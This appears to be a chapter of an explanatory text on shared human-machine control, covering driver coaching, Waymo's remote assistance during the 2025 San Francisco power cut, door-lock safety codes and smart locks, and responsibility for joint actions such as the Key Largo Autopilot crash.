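Traffic managers would have finer control if some drivers could follow instructions precisely. On a busy freeway, one driver brakes, the next brakes a little harder, and the disturbance can grow into a stop-and-go wave. In earlier simulations and full-scale experiments, automated cars smoothed out such waves by keeping a suitable gap, as long as they made up at least 5% of the traffic. *CAN Coach* (Nice, Bunting and colleagues, 2021) investigated whether people in ordinary cars could keep such a gap with a computer's help. The computer sets the target and the person works the pedals, which reverses the usual roles.

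Their device reads speed and radar data from the controller area network (CAN), the wiring through which a car's components exchange messages. It calculates the time gap, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the driver's speed. The device plays a high-pitched sound when the driver should speed up, a low-pitched sound when the driver should slow down, and no sound when the gap is within 0.05 seconds of the target.

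Six university students and staff followed a lead car on a freeway at about 65 miles per hour (29 meters per second), aiming for a gap of 2.25 seconds, or about 65 meters. When they judged the gap by eye, their average gap was off by 0.44 seconds (about 13 meters). With coaching, it was off by 0.05 seconds (about 1.5 meters), and the standard deviation of the gap fell from 0.49 to 0.20 seconds.

Nice and colleagues report a 73% reduction in the average error, which is the mean of all six drivers' separate reductions. One driver's average did not improve because it was already only 0.06 seconds off, but that driver did become steadier. The least accurate driver, who had left an average gap of 3.61 seconds, came within 0.10 seconds of the target with coaching.

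Seeing the lead car still helped the drivers. When the sounds guided them behind a virtual car they could not see, the average error rose to 0.13 seconds. The coaching target also affected spacing. Drivers coached to match the lead car's speed did so, but their average gaps ranged from 52 to 80 meters. With coaching on the time gap, the range was 64 to 69 meters.

In another test, the target switched between 2.25 and 1.8 seconds every minute. Coached drivers had an average error of 0.08 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.30. The car's own adaptive cruise control had a smaller average error (0.03 seconds) but a larger standard deviation (0.40). The comparison somewhat favors the coached drivers, because the cruise-control data include moments when other cars cut in.

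The experiment shows that people can follow this kind of instruction for a short time. Each session lasted about an hour at off-peak times, and Nice and colleagues did not test whether coached drivers would smooth out a real traffic wave. The participants had agreed to cooperate, whereas a commuter late for work might turn the sound off. The device cannot move the car, so it falls outside the strict definition of shared control, and the driver can ignore any instruction.

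### What a remote helper decides

The questions a driverless taxi sends to a remote helper can be quite narrow. Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, designed its cars to treat a traffic signal that has lost power as a four-way stop, but a car may first request confirmation from a remote helper.

The helper answers the question or gives other advice, and the software keeps driving. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) quotes Waymo's statement that these workers "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle." They work from centers in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Only a US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and safety incidents, can move a stopped car.

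This is supervisory control in which the machine usually initiates contact. It makes delays less harmful, as it does with the robot arm on the Moon. If the picture arrives half a second late, a car moving at 10 meters per second is already 5 meters past the place the helper sees, but the delay hardly affects the helper's ability to tell whether a signal is dark.

Senator Markey's office (2026) investigated seven driverless-car companies and found that the delay varied between them and that each appeared to set its own limit on how much was acceptable. Every company also said that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this because of an NTSB investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car.

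A more general reason for doubt is also that a car can reject advice only if it has evidence that the advice is wrong. When its cameras and maps disagree about whether a lane is closed, the car may ask the helper. If the helper wrongly answers that the lane is open, the software may have no better information with which to overrule that answer.

### How many cars one person can help

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can manage the fan-out. A common estimate is:

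fan-out = (time a machine runs alone ÷ time it needs help) + 1

If a car runs alone for 59 minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is 59 ÷ 1 + 1 = 60. The added 1 is the car getting help while the other 59 drive.

This is an upper limit because it assumes that each call arrives just as the previous one ends, whereas real calls overlap. In a simple queueing model, where calls come at random and take one minute on average, callers wait an average of one minute if the helper is busy half the time and nine minutes if the helper is busy 90% of the time. A company that wants quick answers therefore has to pay for helpers who are idle for much of the day.

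Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, including the Event Response Team, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 cars per agent, although some would be parked or charging. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so Waymo has roughly one hour of agent time for every 340 miles.

Averages like these are of little use when calls for help are correlated, meaning that the same event causes many cars to call. With a fan-out of 60, five helpers could serve 300 cars. But if 100 of those cars call at once, the helpers can answer only five a minute. The last cars wait 19 minutes, and the average wait is 9.5 minutes. To keep every wait to a minute or less, the company would need 50 helpers instead of five.

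### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they also sent a "concentrated spike" of confirmation requests, which created a backlog and left some cars waiting long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then suspended its service and told the cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to its depots in waves.

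The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), includes figures that Waymo disclosed to the state regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and had 1,593 stalls of more than two minutes, about two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary from the county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), mention more than 1,500 stalled cars, which appears to be the number of stalls, not vehicles.

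In 96% of these cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times. Waymo (2026) told the regulator that it knew of two cases in which first responders had moved a car, while the city's records show at least four.

Some of the stops had serious effects. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a city transit vehicle for 41 minutes. At the substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo to make room for other crews. During a fire near Grant Avenue, a Waymo blocked a fire department vehicle. A dispatcher called the company at 5:43 p.m. and was still on hold ten minutes later.

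That call went to Waymo's hotline for police, firefighters and paramedics, which is the city's main way to get a stalled car moved. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One waited 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The delays therefore came when the city had the most stalled cars to report.

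The city acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Calls to 911 were about 40% above average that day, and most had nothing to do with driverless cars. The city also failed to record some incidents, because staff put helping people ahead of paperwork.

The fan-out estimate shows how a backlog can form, but a shortage of helpers may be only part of the explanation. Suppose all 7,000 crossings had required a one-minute answer and had taken place between 2:18 p.m., when dispatchers sent firefighters to the substation, and 5:55 p.m., when Waymo suspended service. Spread evenly, the calls would have kept about 32 helpers busy. Two months later, Waymo reported having about 70 on duty. The calls were therefore probably less evenly spread, longer or more numerous than assumed here, or fewer helpers were available. Neither Waymo's post nor the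 city's filing gives the number or length of the calls.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests another possibility, that sorting and assigning calls badly can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. Photographs from that day showed Waymo cars blocking one another. If car A is blocking car B, advising B first achieves nothing, but a queue that treats every car as independent may still put B first.

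Smith also asks what a car should do while it waits for an answer. Under a widely used engineering standard, a Level 4 car must be able to reach a safe condition without human help, while a Level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. Smith says a car arguably belongs in Level 3 if it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not. He wants the standard to set a minimum for a safe enough stop, so that a car waiting for a slow answer would be at the curb instead of in the intersection.

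### Closed lanes and hand signals

Many vehicles in a fleet can also fail in the same way without any calls for help. In November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on the same day, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet.

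Rivers reports that the recall documents describe eight incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them. California had already banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide while it worked on a permanent fix.

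This was Waymo's second recall of the year for a similar problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in July, describes two possible causes. The software could give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or it could fail to recognize the construction zone. The second failure is silent: the car would not request help, so adding helpers would make no difference. Because the cars run similar software, many can make the same mistake.

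In another incident, a Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder while trying to pass a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by this maneuver as a driver new to California, but slowing down and staying behind the police anyway. Human drivers can often work out what an officer wants without knowing the rule, but software that has learned to pass slow vehicles safely may treat the police car like any other slow vehicle.

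The recall over hand signals followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. A human driver would probably remember that an officer was there and wait. The car's software likewise has to keep following the officer's last instruction for a time after losing sight of the officer. If it does so for too long, the car may wait for an officer who has left.

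Waymo finished installing its fix for hand signals on November 6, before it filed the recall. Results from the road will show whether the fix works. NHTSA is also investigating Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, and most of those violations occurred after Waymo said it had installed an update to prevent them.

The failures with hand signals and the power cut are connected, because when the traffic lights went dark in San Francisco, police had to direct traffic by hand at some intersections. A car that treats every dark light as a four-way stop will behave correctly at most of them but wrongly where an officer is directing traffic.

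### When nobody aboard can take over

Unlike the driver of a driver-assisted car, a passenger in a driverless taxi is not expected to take over, and in some vehicles cannot. Tesla began commercial service with a small number of its Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), they have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The agency opened an audit the same day into how Tesla had certified that the vehicles meet federal safety standards.

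Removing the controls also affects people outside the car. San Francisco firefighters who find a driverless taxi in their way first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can move it. If the car had no steering wheel or pedals, the firefighter would need another way to drive it, such as a portable controller that plugs into the car. Otherwise the crew would have to push or tow it, which takes longer and could delay an ambulance waiting behind it.

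The lack of controls prevents a passenger from taking over by mistake, but it makes the car more dependent on its own software and on whoever answers its calls.

### Reducing the surge of calls

Waymo and the city have tried or proposed several remedies since the power cut.

| Remedy | Status | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Give cars information about power cuts so that they ask less often | Waymo announced updates for the whole fleet | Cars make more decisions without a human check |
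| Add staff during a surge | Waymo said it had improved staffing but gave no numbers | Extra helpers must start within minutes |
| Put the most urgent calls first | Waymo said it had created a system for this | The company must know which car is blocking an ambulance |
| Answer first responders within 30 seconds | California law required this from July 2026 | Answering the phone does not move the car |
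| Keep cars away from emergency scenes automatically | The city recommended it; Waymo did not commit to it at a hearing in March 2026 | Cars already inside the area still have to leave |
| Make and rehearse emergency plans that scale with the size of the fleet | The city asked state regulators to require this | A plan may not anticipate the next kind of emergency |

Reducing the number of calls shortens waits more than adding a few helpers. In the earlier example, 100 cars called five helpers and the last ones waited 19 minutes. If better information about the power cut meant that only one car in ten had to call, the longest wait would fall to one minute with the same five helpers.

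Some of the calls in San Francisco may have been unnecessary. Waymo told the regulator that, unless it reviews each stop by hand, it cannot always be sure a car needed the help it received. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. They made sense when only a few cars sent requests at a time, but they created a hazard in a large fleet.

Putting urgent calls first also adds little delay for the other cars. If five of the 100 cars are blocking emergency vehicles, the five helpers can deal with those cars immediately and leave the other 95 until later. In a queue that ignores urgency, those five cars would wait 9.5 minutes on average. Identifying them is harder. A car's cameras may show an ambulance behind it, but a dispatcher who knows about a fire two streets away also needs a way to move a car up the queue without waiting on hold.

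Suspending the service does not end the disruption immediately. Waymo reported suspending service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most complaints about Waymo's cars between 6 and 8 p.m. Cars that had stalled still needed help or retrieval, and a car can pull over only if it has a clear path to the curb.

People disagree about how much of this should be left to companies. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), argues that the power cut shows remote assistance needs to be regulated. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives defended adjusting staff to demand. They would not disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars or how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic, according to SFCTA. Without those figures, outsiders cannot calculate how the fleet would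 cope with a larger emergency.

A company could also apply one answer to many cars. When hundreds of cars send requests to confirm that a dark signal is a four-way stop, a helper could confirm it once for the whole district. That would nearly eliminate the queue, but a mistake would reach every car in the district at once, including those approaching an intersection where an officer is directing traffic. Limiting each shared answer to intersections where the cars' cameras show no officer would reduce this risk, if the software can reliably recognize one.

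## Building locks: security, escape and the right to override

A guard responsible for 200 doors handles only the exceptions and leaves the rest to software, much like a remote helper for driverless taxis. Sharing control is difficult because several people have the right to overrule the software, and their rights depend on which side of the door they are on. People need permission to enter but can normally leave without asking.

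### From card to open door

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Credential | A card, phone or code that stands for a person, whoever is carrying it |
| Reader | Takes the credential's number and passes it to the controller |
| Controller | Compares the number with a list of permitted people, doors and hours |
| Lock | Holds the door shut until the controller, a key or the exit device releases it |
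| Door sensor | Detects whether the door is open, so that an alarm can sound if someone forces it or props it open |
| Exit device | Opens the door from inside, usually with a bar or lever |
| Fire-alarm link | Releases certain locks when smoke detectors or sprinklers activate |
| Guard's console | Shows alarms and lets a guard lock or unlock doors remotely |

Ceragioli, Galletta and Lunati (2026), in *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies*, model a building whose parts exchange messages through a cloud service. The badge reader sends a code to one program, which checks it against the access list and sends the lock a message to open. Another program collects smoke readings. If the readings pass a threshold, it sends a fire message that unlocks the doors, sounds the alarms and brings the elevator to the ground floor.

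If the access list exists only on a distant server, a network outage can stop every card from working. Designers can keep a copy in a controller near the door, but then someone whose permission is revoked during the outage can still get in. Alcaraz and Lopez, in *Secure Interoperability in Cyber-Physical Systems*, discuss a related problem in power grids, where one computer decides who may have access and another enforces the decision. They consider letting field devices contact the first computer directly when the usual link is congested during a crisis.

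Suppose 400 people work in a building and each opens four locked doors a day. Software grants those 1,600 openings, while a guard might admit a dozen visitors. This is shared control only in the wider sense, since the guard and the software rarely act on the same door at the same moment. Nobody has authority over every door in both directions, because an occupant can leave by pushing a bar even when the schedule keeps the door locked, and a firefighter with a key can open a door that the guard has locked.

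### When the power fails

When the power fails, a fail-safe lock unlocks because it needs power to stay locked, while a fail-secure lock stays locked because it needs power to unlock. Lori Greene points out in *Fail safe vs. fail secure* that both terms describe the outside of the door, and that most products let people out either way. A pharmacy might want a fail-secure lock on its storeroom so that a power cut does not open the room to the public, and staff inside could still leave by turning the handle.

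Greene, who works for a lock manufacturer, also writes the door-hardware website iDigHardware. According to its *FAQs About Fail Safe and Fail Secure* (2022), doors that lead from a stairwell back onto a floor need fail-safe hardware on the stairwell side so that people can leave the stairs. If the door is fire-rated, the designer cannot use a fail-safe electric strike, a device in the frame that releases the latch, because a fire door must stay latched to hold back flames and smoke. A suitable lock frees the handle but leaves the latch in place.

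Neither kind of lock protects people from a software fault. If the controller freezes while the electricity is on, a fail-safe lock stays locked. A lock with a four-hour backup battery can also stay locked for the first four hours of a power cut. Free exit therefore requires a way to open the door without the controller, such as a mechanical panic bar, which pulls back the latch when pushed, whether or not the electronics work.

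An electromagnetic lock holds a door shut with a magnet instead of a latch, so the only way to release it is to cut the power. A draft revision of the National Fire Protection Association's Life Safety Code (NFPA, 2024) covers locks that open when a sensor detects someone approaching from inside. Such a door also needs a release device within 5 feet, which must cut the lock's power directly, independently of the locking electronics, for at least 30 seconds. The draft would allow a device that people wave at instead of pressing if it is independent of the first sensor, because otherwise one fault could disable both.

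### The right to leave

*Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes*, from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), requires that employees be able to open an exit door from inside at all times without keys, tools or special knowledge. OSHA (1981) applied this rule to a security system at a research building of the manufacturer Johns-Manville. It objected to any electronic device that people must press before the panic bar will work, because employees in a smoke-filled room would be trapped if they could not find it. OSHA accepts a relay that alerts a guard when someone leaves, provided it does not hold the door shut.

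Managers can defeat the rule without any electronics. J. J. Keller's *Exit strategy* (2025) describes a Wisconsin store where, in 2021, inspectors found exit doors fastened from inside with a bike lock and a board. The doors needed repairs to close properly, so managers had kept the building secure by blocking the exits. They said they often did this while employees were inside.

The International Building Code (IBC) is a model that US states and cities adopt with their own changes. It requires almost every exit door to unlatch with a single motion, as iDigHardware explains. Prisons are one exception. Some health care units, including dementia wards and newborn nurseries, may also keep doors locked until an evacuation. The International Code Council (ICC), which publishes the IBC, allows this only in buildings with sprinklers or automatic fire detection, and the doors must unlock when either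 system activates.

Shops, airports and some other buildings can use a milder exception, the delayed exit. iDigHardware's *Decoded Delayed Egress Locks* (2026) compares the rules in the two main families of US codes, which agree on the basic sequence:

1. Someone pushes on the door or its bar. A force of no more than 15 pounds, applied for no more than 3 seconds, must be enough to start the timer.
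2. An alarm sounds at the door and the countdown begins.
3. The lock releases after 15 seconds, or after 30 if the local code official has approved the longer delay.
4. The lock stays released in the exit direction until someone rearms it by hand.

The longest wait from the first push is therefore 18 seconds, or 33 with approval. A guard running at 4 meters per second can cover 60 meters in a 15-second delay, which may be enough to reach a shoplifter or a child who has wandered off. Under Minnesota's *Section 1010 Doors, Gates and Turnstiles (Fire Code)* (2020), pushing on the bar starts an irreversible process, so a guard who is suspicious of the person at the door cannot extend the wait.

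The delay must switch off immediately if the sprinklers or fire detectors activate or the power fails. The IBC family also requires a switch that turns it off, located at the fire command center or another approved place. In most buildings, these codes allow only one delayed door on any escape route, but hospitals, nursing homes and similar institutions may have two if the combined delay is no more than 30 seconds. Local rules can be stricter. New York City's code, as published by American Legal Publishing, bars delayed exits from places of assembly, schools, factories and high-hazard buildings, although museums can apply for special approval.

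### A lockdown and a fire alarm together

Suppose a guard locks down a school because of an intruder, and a minute later a smoke detector sets off the fire alarm. *Martyn's Law awaited statutory guidance now published*, by the law firm Bevan Brittan, describes a lockdown under new British counter-terrorism law as preventing people from entering or leaving. Taken literally, stopping people from leaving conflicts with the need to escape a fire. The UK government's *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025 statutory guidance* says that the new law does not replace fire-safety law, so an organization has to satisfy both.

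The system can resolve most of the conflict by treating the two sides of each door separately, because a lockdown is mainly meant to keep an attacker out of rooms and a fire alarm is meant to let people leave them. The table gives an order of priority that fits the US rules.

| Door | Lockdown command | Fire command | Which should win | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main entrance, from outside | Lock | Unlock for firefighters | Lockdown | Police or firefighters with a key; a guard who can see who is there |
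| Ordinary exit, from inside | Keep people in | Let people out | Fire; exit stays free even without an alarm | Nobody |
| Delayed exit, from inside | Keep the delay | Remove the delay | Fire | Staff may restore the delay after the emergency |
| Classroom, from the corridor | Lock | Unlock | Lockdown | The teacher inside; police or firefighters with a key |
| Door from the stairs to a floor | Lock | Unlock | Fire, either automatically or on a firefighter's signal | The officer in charge at the fire command center |

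Keeping the entrance locked during a fire works only if firefighters can open it. iDigHardware's *Catching Up* (2025) reports that the 2027 model codes will require schools to have at least one door on each face of the building that opens from outside with a key.

Simpler rules would be easier to program but more dangerous. If the fire command overrode the lockdown on both sides of every door, smoke from any source would unlock the classrooms for someone in the corridor. An attacker could get the same result by pulling a fire alarm. NFPA's draft limits this risk for sensor-released doors by not requiring a manual alarm to unlock them, even from inside. If the lockdown always overrode the fire command, it could trap people in a burning building.

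Always following the latest command would make the outcome depend on timing. If the guard ordered the lockdown a minute after the fire alarm, exits would lock again while people were walking toward them. Under NFPA's draft, doors released by the alarm stay unlocked in the exit direction until someone resets the alarm system by hand. The guard could also decide each case, but then every door would depend on one person, who might be on the phone to the police and unable to tell whether the smoke came from a fire.

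The stairs are the hardest case, because the same door can be an escape route and an attacker's way in. iDigHardware's *MSD Commission* (2018) explains that the IBC requires locked stair doors to release on a signal from the fire command center, which firefighters usually send. The code does not require them to release automatically when the alarm sounds. NFPA's draft offers several options for stairs serving more than four stories, including automatic release with the alarm. Automatic release helps people in a smoky stairwell immediately, but it could give an attacker there access to every floor. A manual signal lets someone consider both dangers first, but if firefighters take six minutes to arrive, people may face locked doors for that long.

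### When gunfire set off the fire alarm

A lockdown and a fire alarm coincided at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida, on February 14, 2018. According to the state commission's *Draft Findings & Recommendations* (2019), the attacker entered the building through an unlocked, unstaffed door. The muzzle flash, gun smoke or dust shaken from the ceiling then triggered the fire alarm without anyone pulling an alarm handle.

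The first Code Red lockdown call came 3 minutes and 16 seconds after the first shots, and no teacher in the building reported hearing it. The hallways had no loudspeakers. Teachers who heard gunfire before the fire alarm kept their students inside, while those who heard the alarm first led theirs out. Teachers could lock the classroom doors only from the hallway, and they were reluctant to step out to lock them. The attacker shot people through the windows in the doors and never entered a classroom.

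The students who walked into the hallway were following the alarm's clear instruction, as they had practiced, but it was wrong for the situation. Better priority rules for the electronic locks would not have protected them. The case resembles the failures of awareness in partly automated cars, except that here a working safety system misled the people who relied on it.

One response has been to require different locks. The 2027 IBC will require doors in schools and colleges to be lockable from inside the room, according to iDigHardware (2025). Another has been to change what people do when the alarm sounds. WPLN's *Fire or active shooter* reports that during a 2023 shooting at the Covenant School in Nashville, at least one teacher stepped into the hallway, thinking the alarm might be a fire drill. Tennessee then passed *HB1644*, which requires every school to have a procedure for finding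 out why a fire alarm went off.

Schools had to have the procedure in place by January 1, 2025. The State of Tennessee's *Fire Alarm Delayed Evacuation Response Guidance* tells them to develop it with the local fire department and police and to follow the fire codes. The check delays evacuation if the fire is real. Cameras and a working public-address system could shorten the delay, since a person in the office could look at the hallway and announce what to do.

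### Smart locks at home

A household has no guard or fire command center, so residents make the rules, issue the keys and deal with the failures. For *Exploring the Usability, Security, and Privacy of Smart Locks*, Hazazi and Shehab (2023) interviewed 29 people in the United States who had used a smart lock for at least two months and shared access to it. Twenty had bought one for convenience and eight for security. The features they used most were automatic locking and checking remotely whether the door was locked.

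Sixteen participants had given access to people outside the household, such as babysitters, contractors and dog walkers. A dog walker's code might work only between 10 and 11 in the morning, a limit that an ordinary key can't impose. Eight participants had been locked out at least once because of the lock, mostly when its battery died or it lost its internet connection. The sample is too small and self-selected to show how common such lockouts are, but a mechanical lock needs neither a battery nor an internet connection.

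Withdrawing access can also fail. Some smart locks connect to the internet through the user's phone to check an online list of who may come in. If a former partner loses permission but keeps the phone offline, the lock cannot fetch the new list and still opens. Only three participants knew about this weakness before the researchers showed them a video of it. One pointed out how dangerous it could be for someone who had removed a stalker's access. Even so, 19 said they would not go back to a traditional lock if theirs had the problem. *Smart Locks*, an earlier security analysis of five commercial models, found flaws that could let attackers into a home.

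Owners can also connect a lock to other devices. In *Exploring End Users' Perceptions of Smart Lock Automation* (2024), Hazazi and Shehab asked 21 smart-lock owners to write rules for an imaginary house with 11 kinds of device. The owners wrote 87 usable rules, and in 71 of them the lock acted on information from another source. One rule unlocked the front door when a detector sensed smoke. Another unlocked it after 7 a.m. on weekdays, which would also happen while the family was on vacation.

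For rules meant to protect people from fire or burglary, participants worried more that the rule would fail to run, but for convenience rules they worried more that it would run at the wrong time and open the door to a stranger. This suggests that a designer should not set one level of sensitivity for every automatic action.

The rules can also conflict. Two participants wrote a rule that locks the front door at 10 p.m. If the same house had the smoke rule, a fire detected at 9:58 would unlock the door, and the timer would lock it again two minutes later. Residents could usually still turn the bolt by hand from inside, but a neighbor or firefighter could no longer walk in. "If this, then that" rules therefore need an order of priority, as a school's do.

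Researchers appear to have studied shared control of locks far less than shared control of cars or wheelchairs. A single review of driver takeovers combined 129 studies, while Hazazi and Shehab describe research on smart locks from the user's perspective as limited. Their own studies rely on interviews and imagined rules. An experiment could instead put people in a building where the software makes mistakes, and measure how soon they notice the mistakes and whether they can override the software.

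### Access decisions by software

A lock can revoke someone's access without a network if it is designed to. *Access Hoare Logic* (2025) analyzes a hotel system in which each card carries two electronic keys, the previous guest's and the new guest's. When the new guest first uses the card, the previous guest's key matches the one stored in the lock, so the lock opens and stores the new guest's key instead. From then on, the new guest's key opens the lock and the previous guest's card no longer works.

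The old card keeps working until the new guest first opens the door. But the lock needs no online list, so nobody can keep their access by staying offline. The rule is short enough to prove formally, and *Access Hoare Logic* uses the rule to test whether a lock's program grants access under the right conditions.

Proofs are harder when people state the rules in ordinary language. *Say What You Mean* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a parent who wants to keep guests out after 10 p.m. The developer's version of the rule stops applying at midnight, so the door opens for a guest at 2 a.m. and nothing warns the parent. The paper's system, LACE, uses a language model to turn such instructions into formal rules. It then checks that the rules match the instructions and do not contradict one another.

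When someone requests access, LACE looks up the relevant rules, and a language model decides ambiguous or context-dependent cases. A conventional rule checker then checks the decision before it takes effect, much as a safety filter checks a driver's command. In tests on smart-home requests, every rule that passed the checks was correct, and the best model made the right access decision up to 88% of the time.

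That still leaves about one wrong decision in eight. The tests covered smart-home devices in general, and a wrong decision about a television matters much less than one about a front door. For a lock, the model could recommend opening the door and ask the resident to confirm. Simple cases, such as a valid code at a permitted hour, don't need a language model.

A building can be insecure even if the rule for each device is correct, because devices influence one another. In Ceragioli and colleagues' model building, an attacker takes over a minor device, such as a light bulb. If each device may receive only messages addressed to its own name, the attacker can reconnect the bulb under the name "#", which the messaging system treats as "everything". The bulb can then receive messages meant for other devices. The researchers built a tool that maps which devices can affect which others, directly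 or through a chain, so that a designer can look for a path from the bulb to a lock.

Some of those paths have to exist. A smoke sensor must be able to unlock doors so that people can escape a fire, but this means an attacker who controls the sensor can unlock them too. A safer design lets the fire message unlock doors only from the inside and keeps the outside handle locked, so a false alarm would let people leave without letting the attacker in.

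## Who is responsible for a joint action

When a driver and a car's software steer together, the car may do something that neither would have made it do alone. For example, if one steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the car may drive straight into it. The driver and the engineers can both truthfully say that the command from their side was safe, but responsibility under traffic law usually depends on identifying one person who was driving.

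A joint action of this kind led to a death in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the crash. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane rural road using Autopilot, which was limited to 45 miles per hour there. McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 miles per hour while the car kept steering, then dropped a phone and bent down to find it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but did not warn him of them or brake. Autopilot shut off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the crash, about 46 meters from the Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

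McGee had chosen the speed and the software was steering, but neither stopped the car. McGee admitted not watching the road but testified to believing that the car would stop for a parked vehicle. A jury later had to decide how to divide the fault between McGee and Tesla.

### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines responsibility gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible. The argument that automation creates such gaps is that it can leave nobody meeting the conditions for blame. According to *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), criminal responsibility usually depends on knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Suppose a car's software misreads a lane line and the car enters the next lane 1.5 seconds later. An attentive driver may have no time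 to prevent a crash, and engineers who tested the software carefully may never have seen the error, so someone could die without anyone having done anything blameworthy.

One objection is that many apparent gaps in responsibility are due to missing information. When hundreds of people have worked on a product, outsiders can't tell whose decision mattered, but better records might show this. Another objection is that victims can receive compensation even if nobody deserves blame. Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it was careful. These objections make the problem smaller, but they do not show that someone is to blame for every crash. Ordinary machines also cause accidents that are nobody's fault, so automation has not created an entirely new problem.

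Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that misplaced blame can fall on the nearest human operator in a complex automated system, even if that person had little control. This protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, because they thought there was too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. News reports emphasized human error, although managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe that helped start the accident.

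Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew failed to recover. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane. Elish traces part of the blame placed on the pilots to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so only the pilot can officially have failed if the handover then goes wrong.

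Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had already assigned fault to the manufacturer. Operators may therefore be more likely to be blamed when the public hears about an accident before anyone has investigated it.

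A few well-known accidents cannot show how often operators take unfair blame, and sometimes the operator is at fault. McGee would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away. Elish also writes about public perceptions rather than legal liability, so an operator the newspapers blame may still win in court. But Elish warns that people who believe an accident was their fault may never make a claim.

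### Meaningful human control in one overtaking maneuver

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want designers to prevent responsibility gaps. They took the term "meaningful human control" from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it was popular but lacked a detailed theory. Having a person involved is not enough, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has little real control.

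They propose two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions always be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or operation.

Suppose a car controls its own speed and helps the driver steer along a two-lane road. The driver wants to pass a slow van. A motorcyclist is just ahead of the van, and another car is approaching in the opposite lane. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes four kinds of reasons that such a car should track.

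| Kind of reason | The driver's reason | How the car could fail to track it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Not endangering the motorcyclist | It moves back into the lane without leaving enough room |
| Strategic | Getting home | It starts to overtake just before the driver's turn |
| Tactical | Passing before the other car arrives | It resists when the driver pulls out |
| Operational | Steering smoothly | It jerks the wheel |

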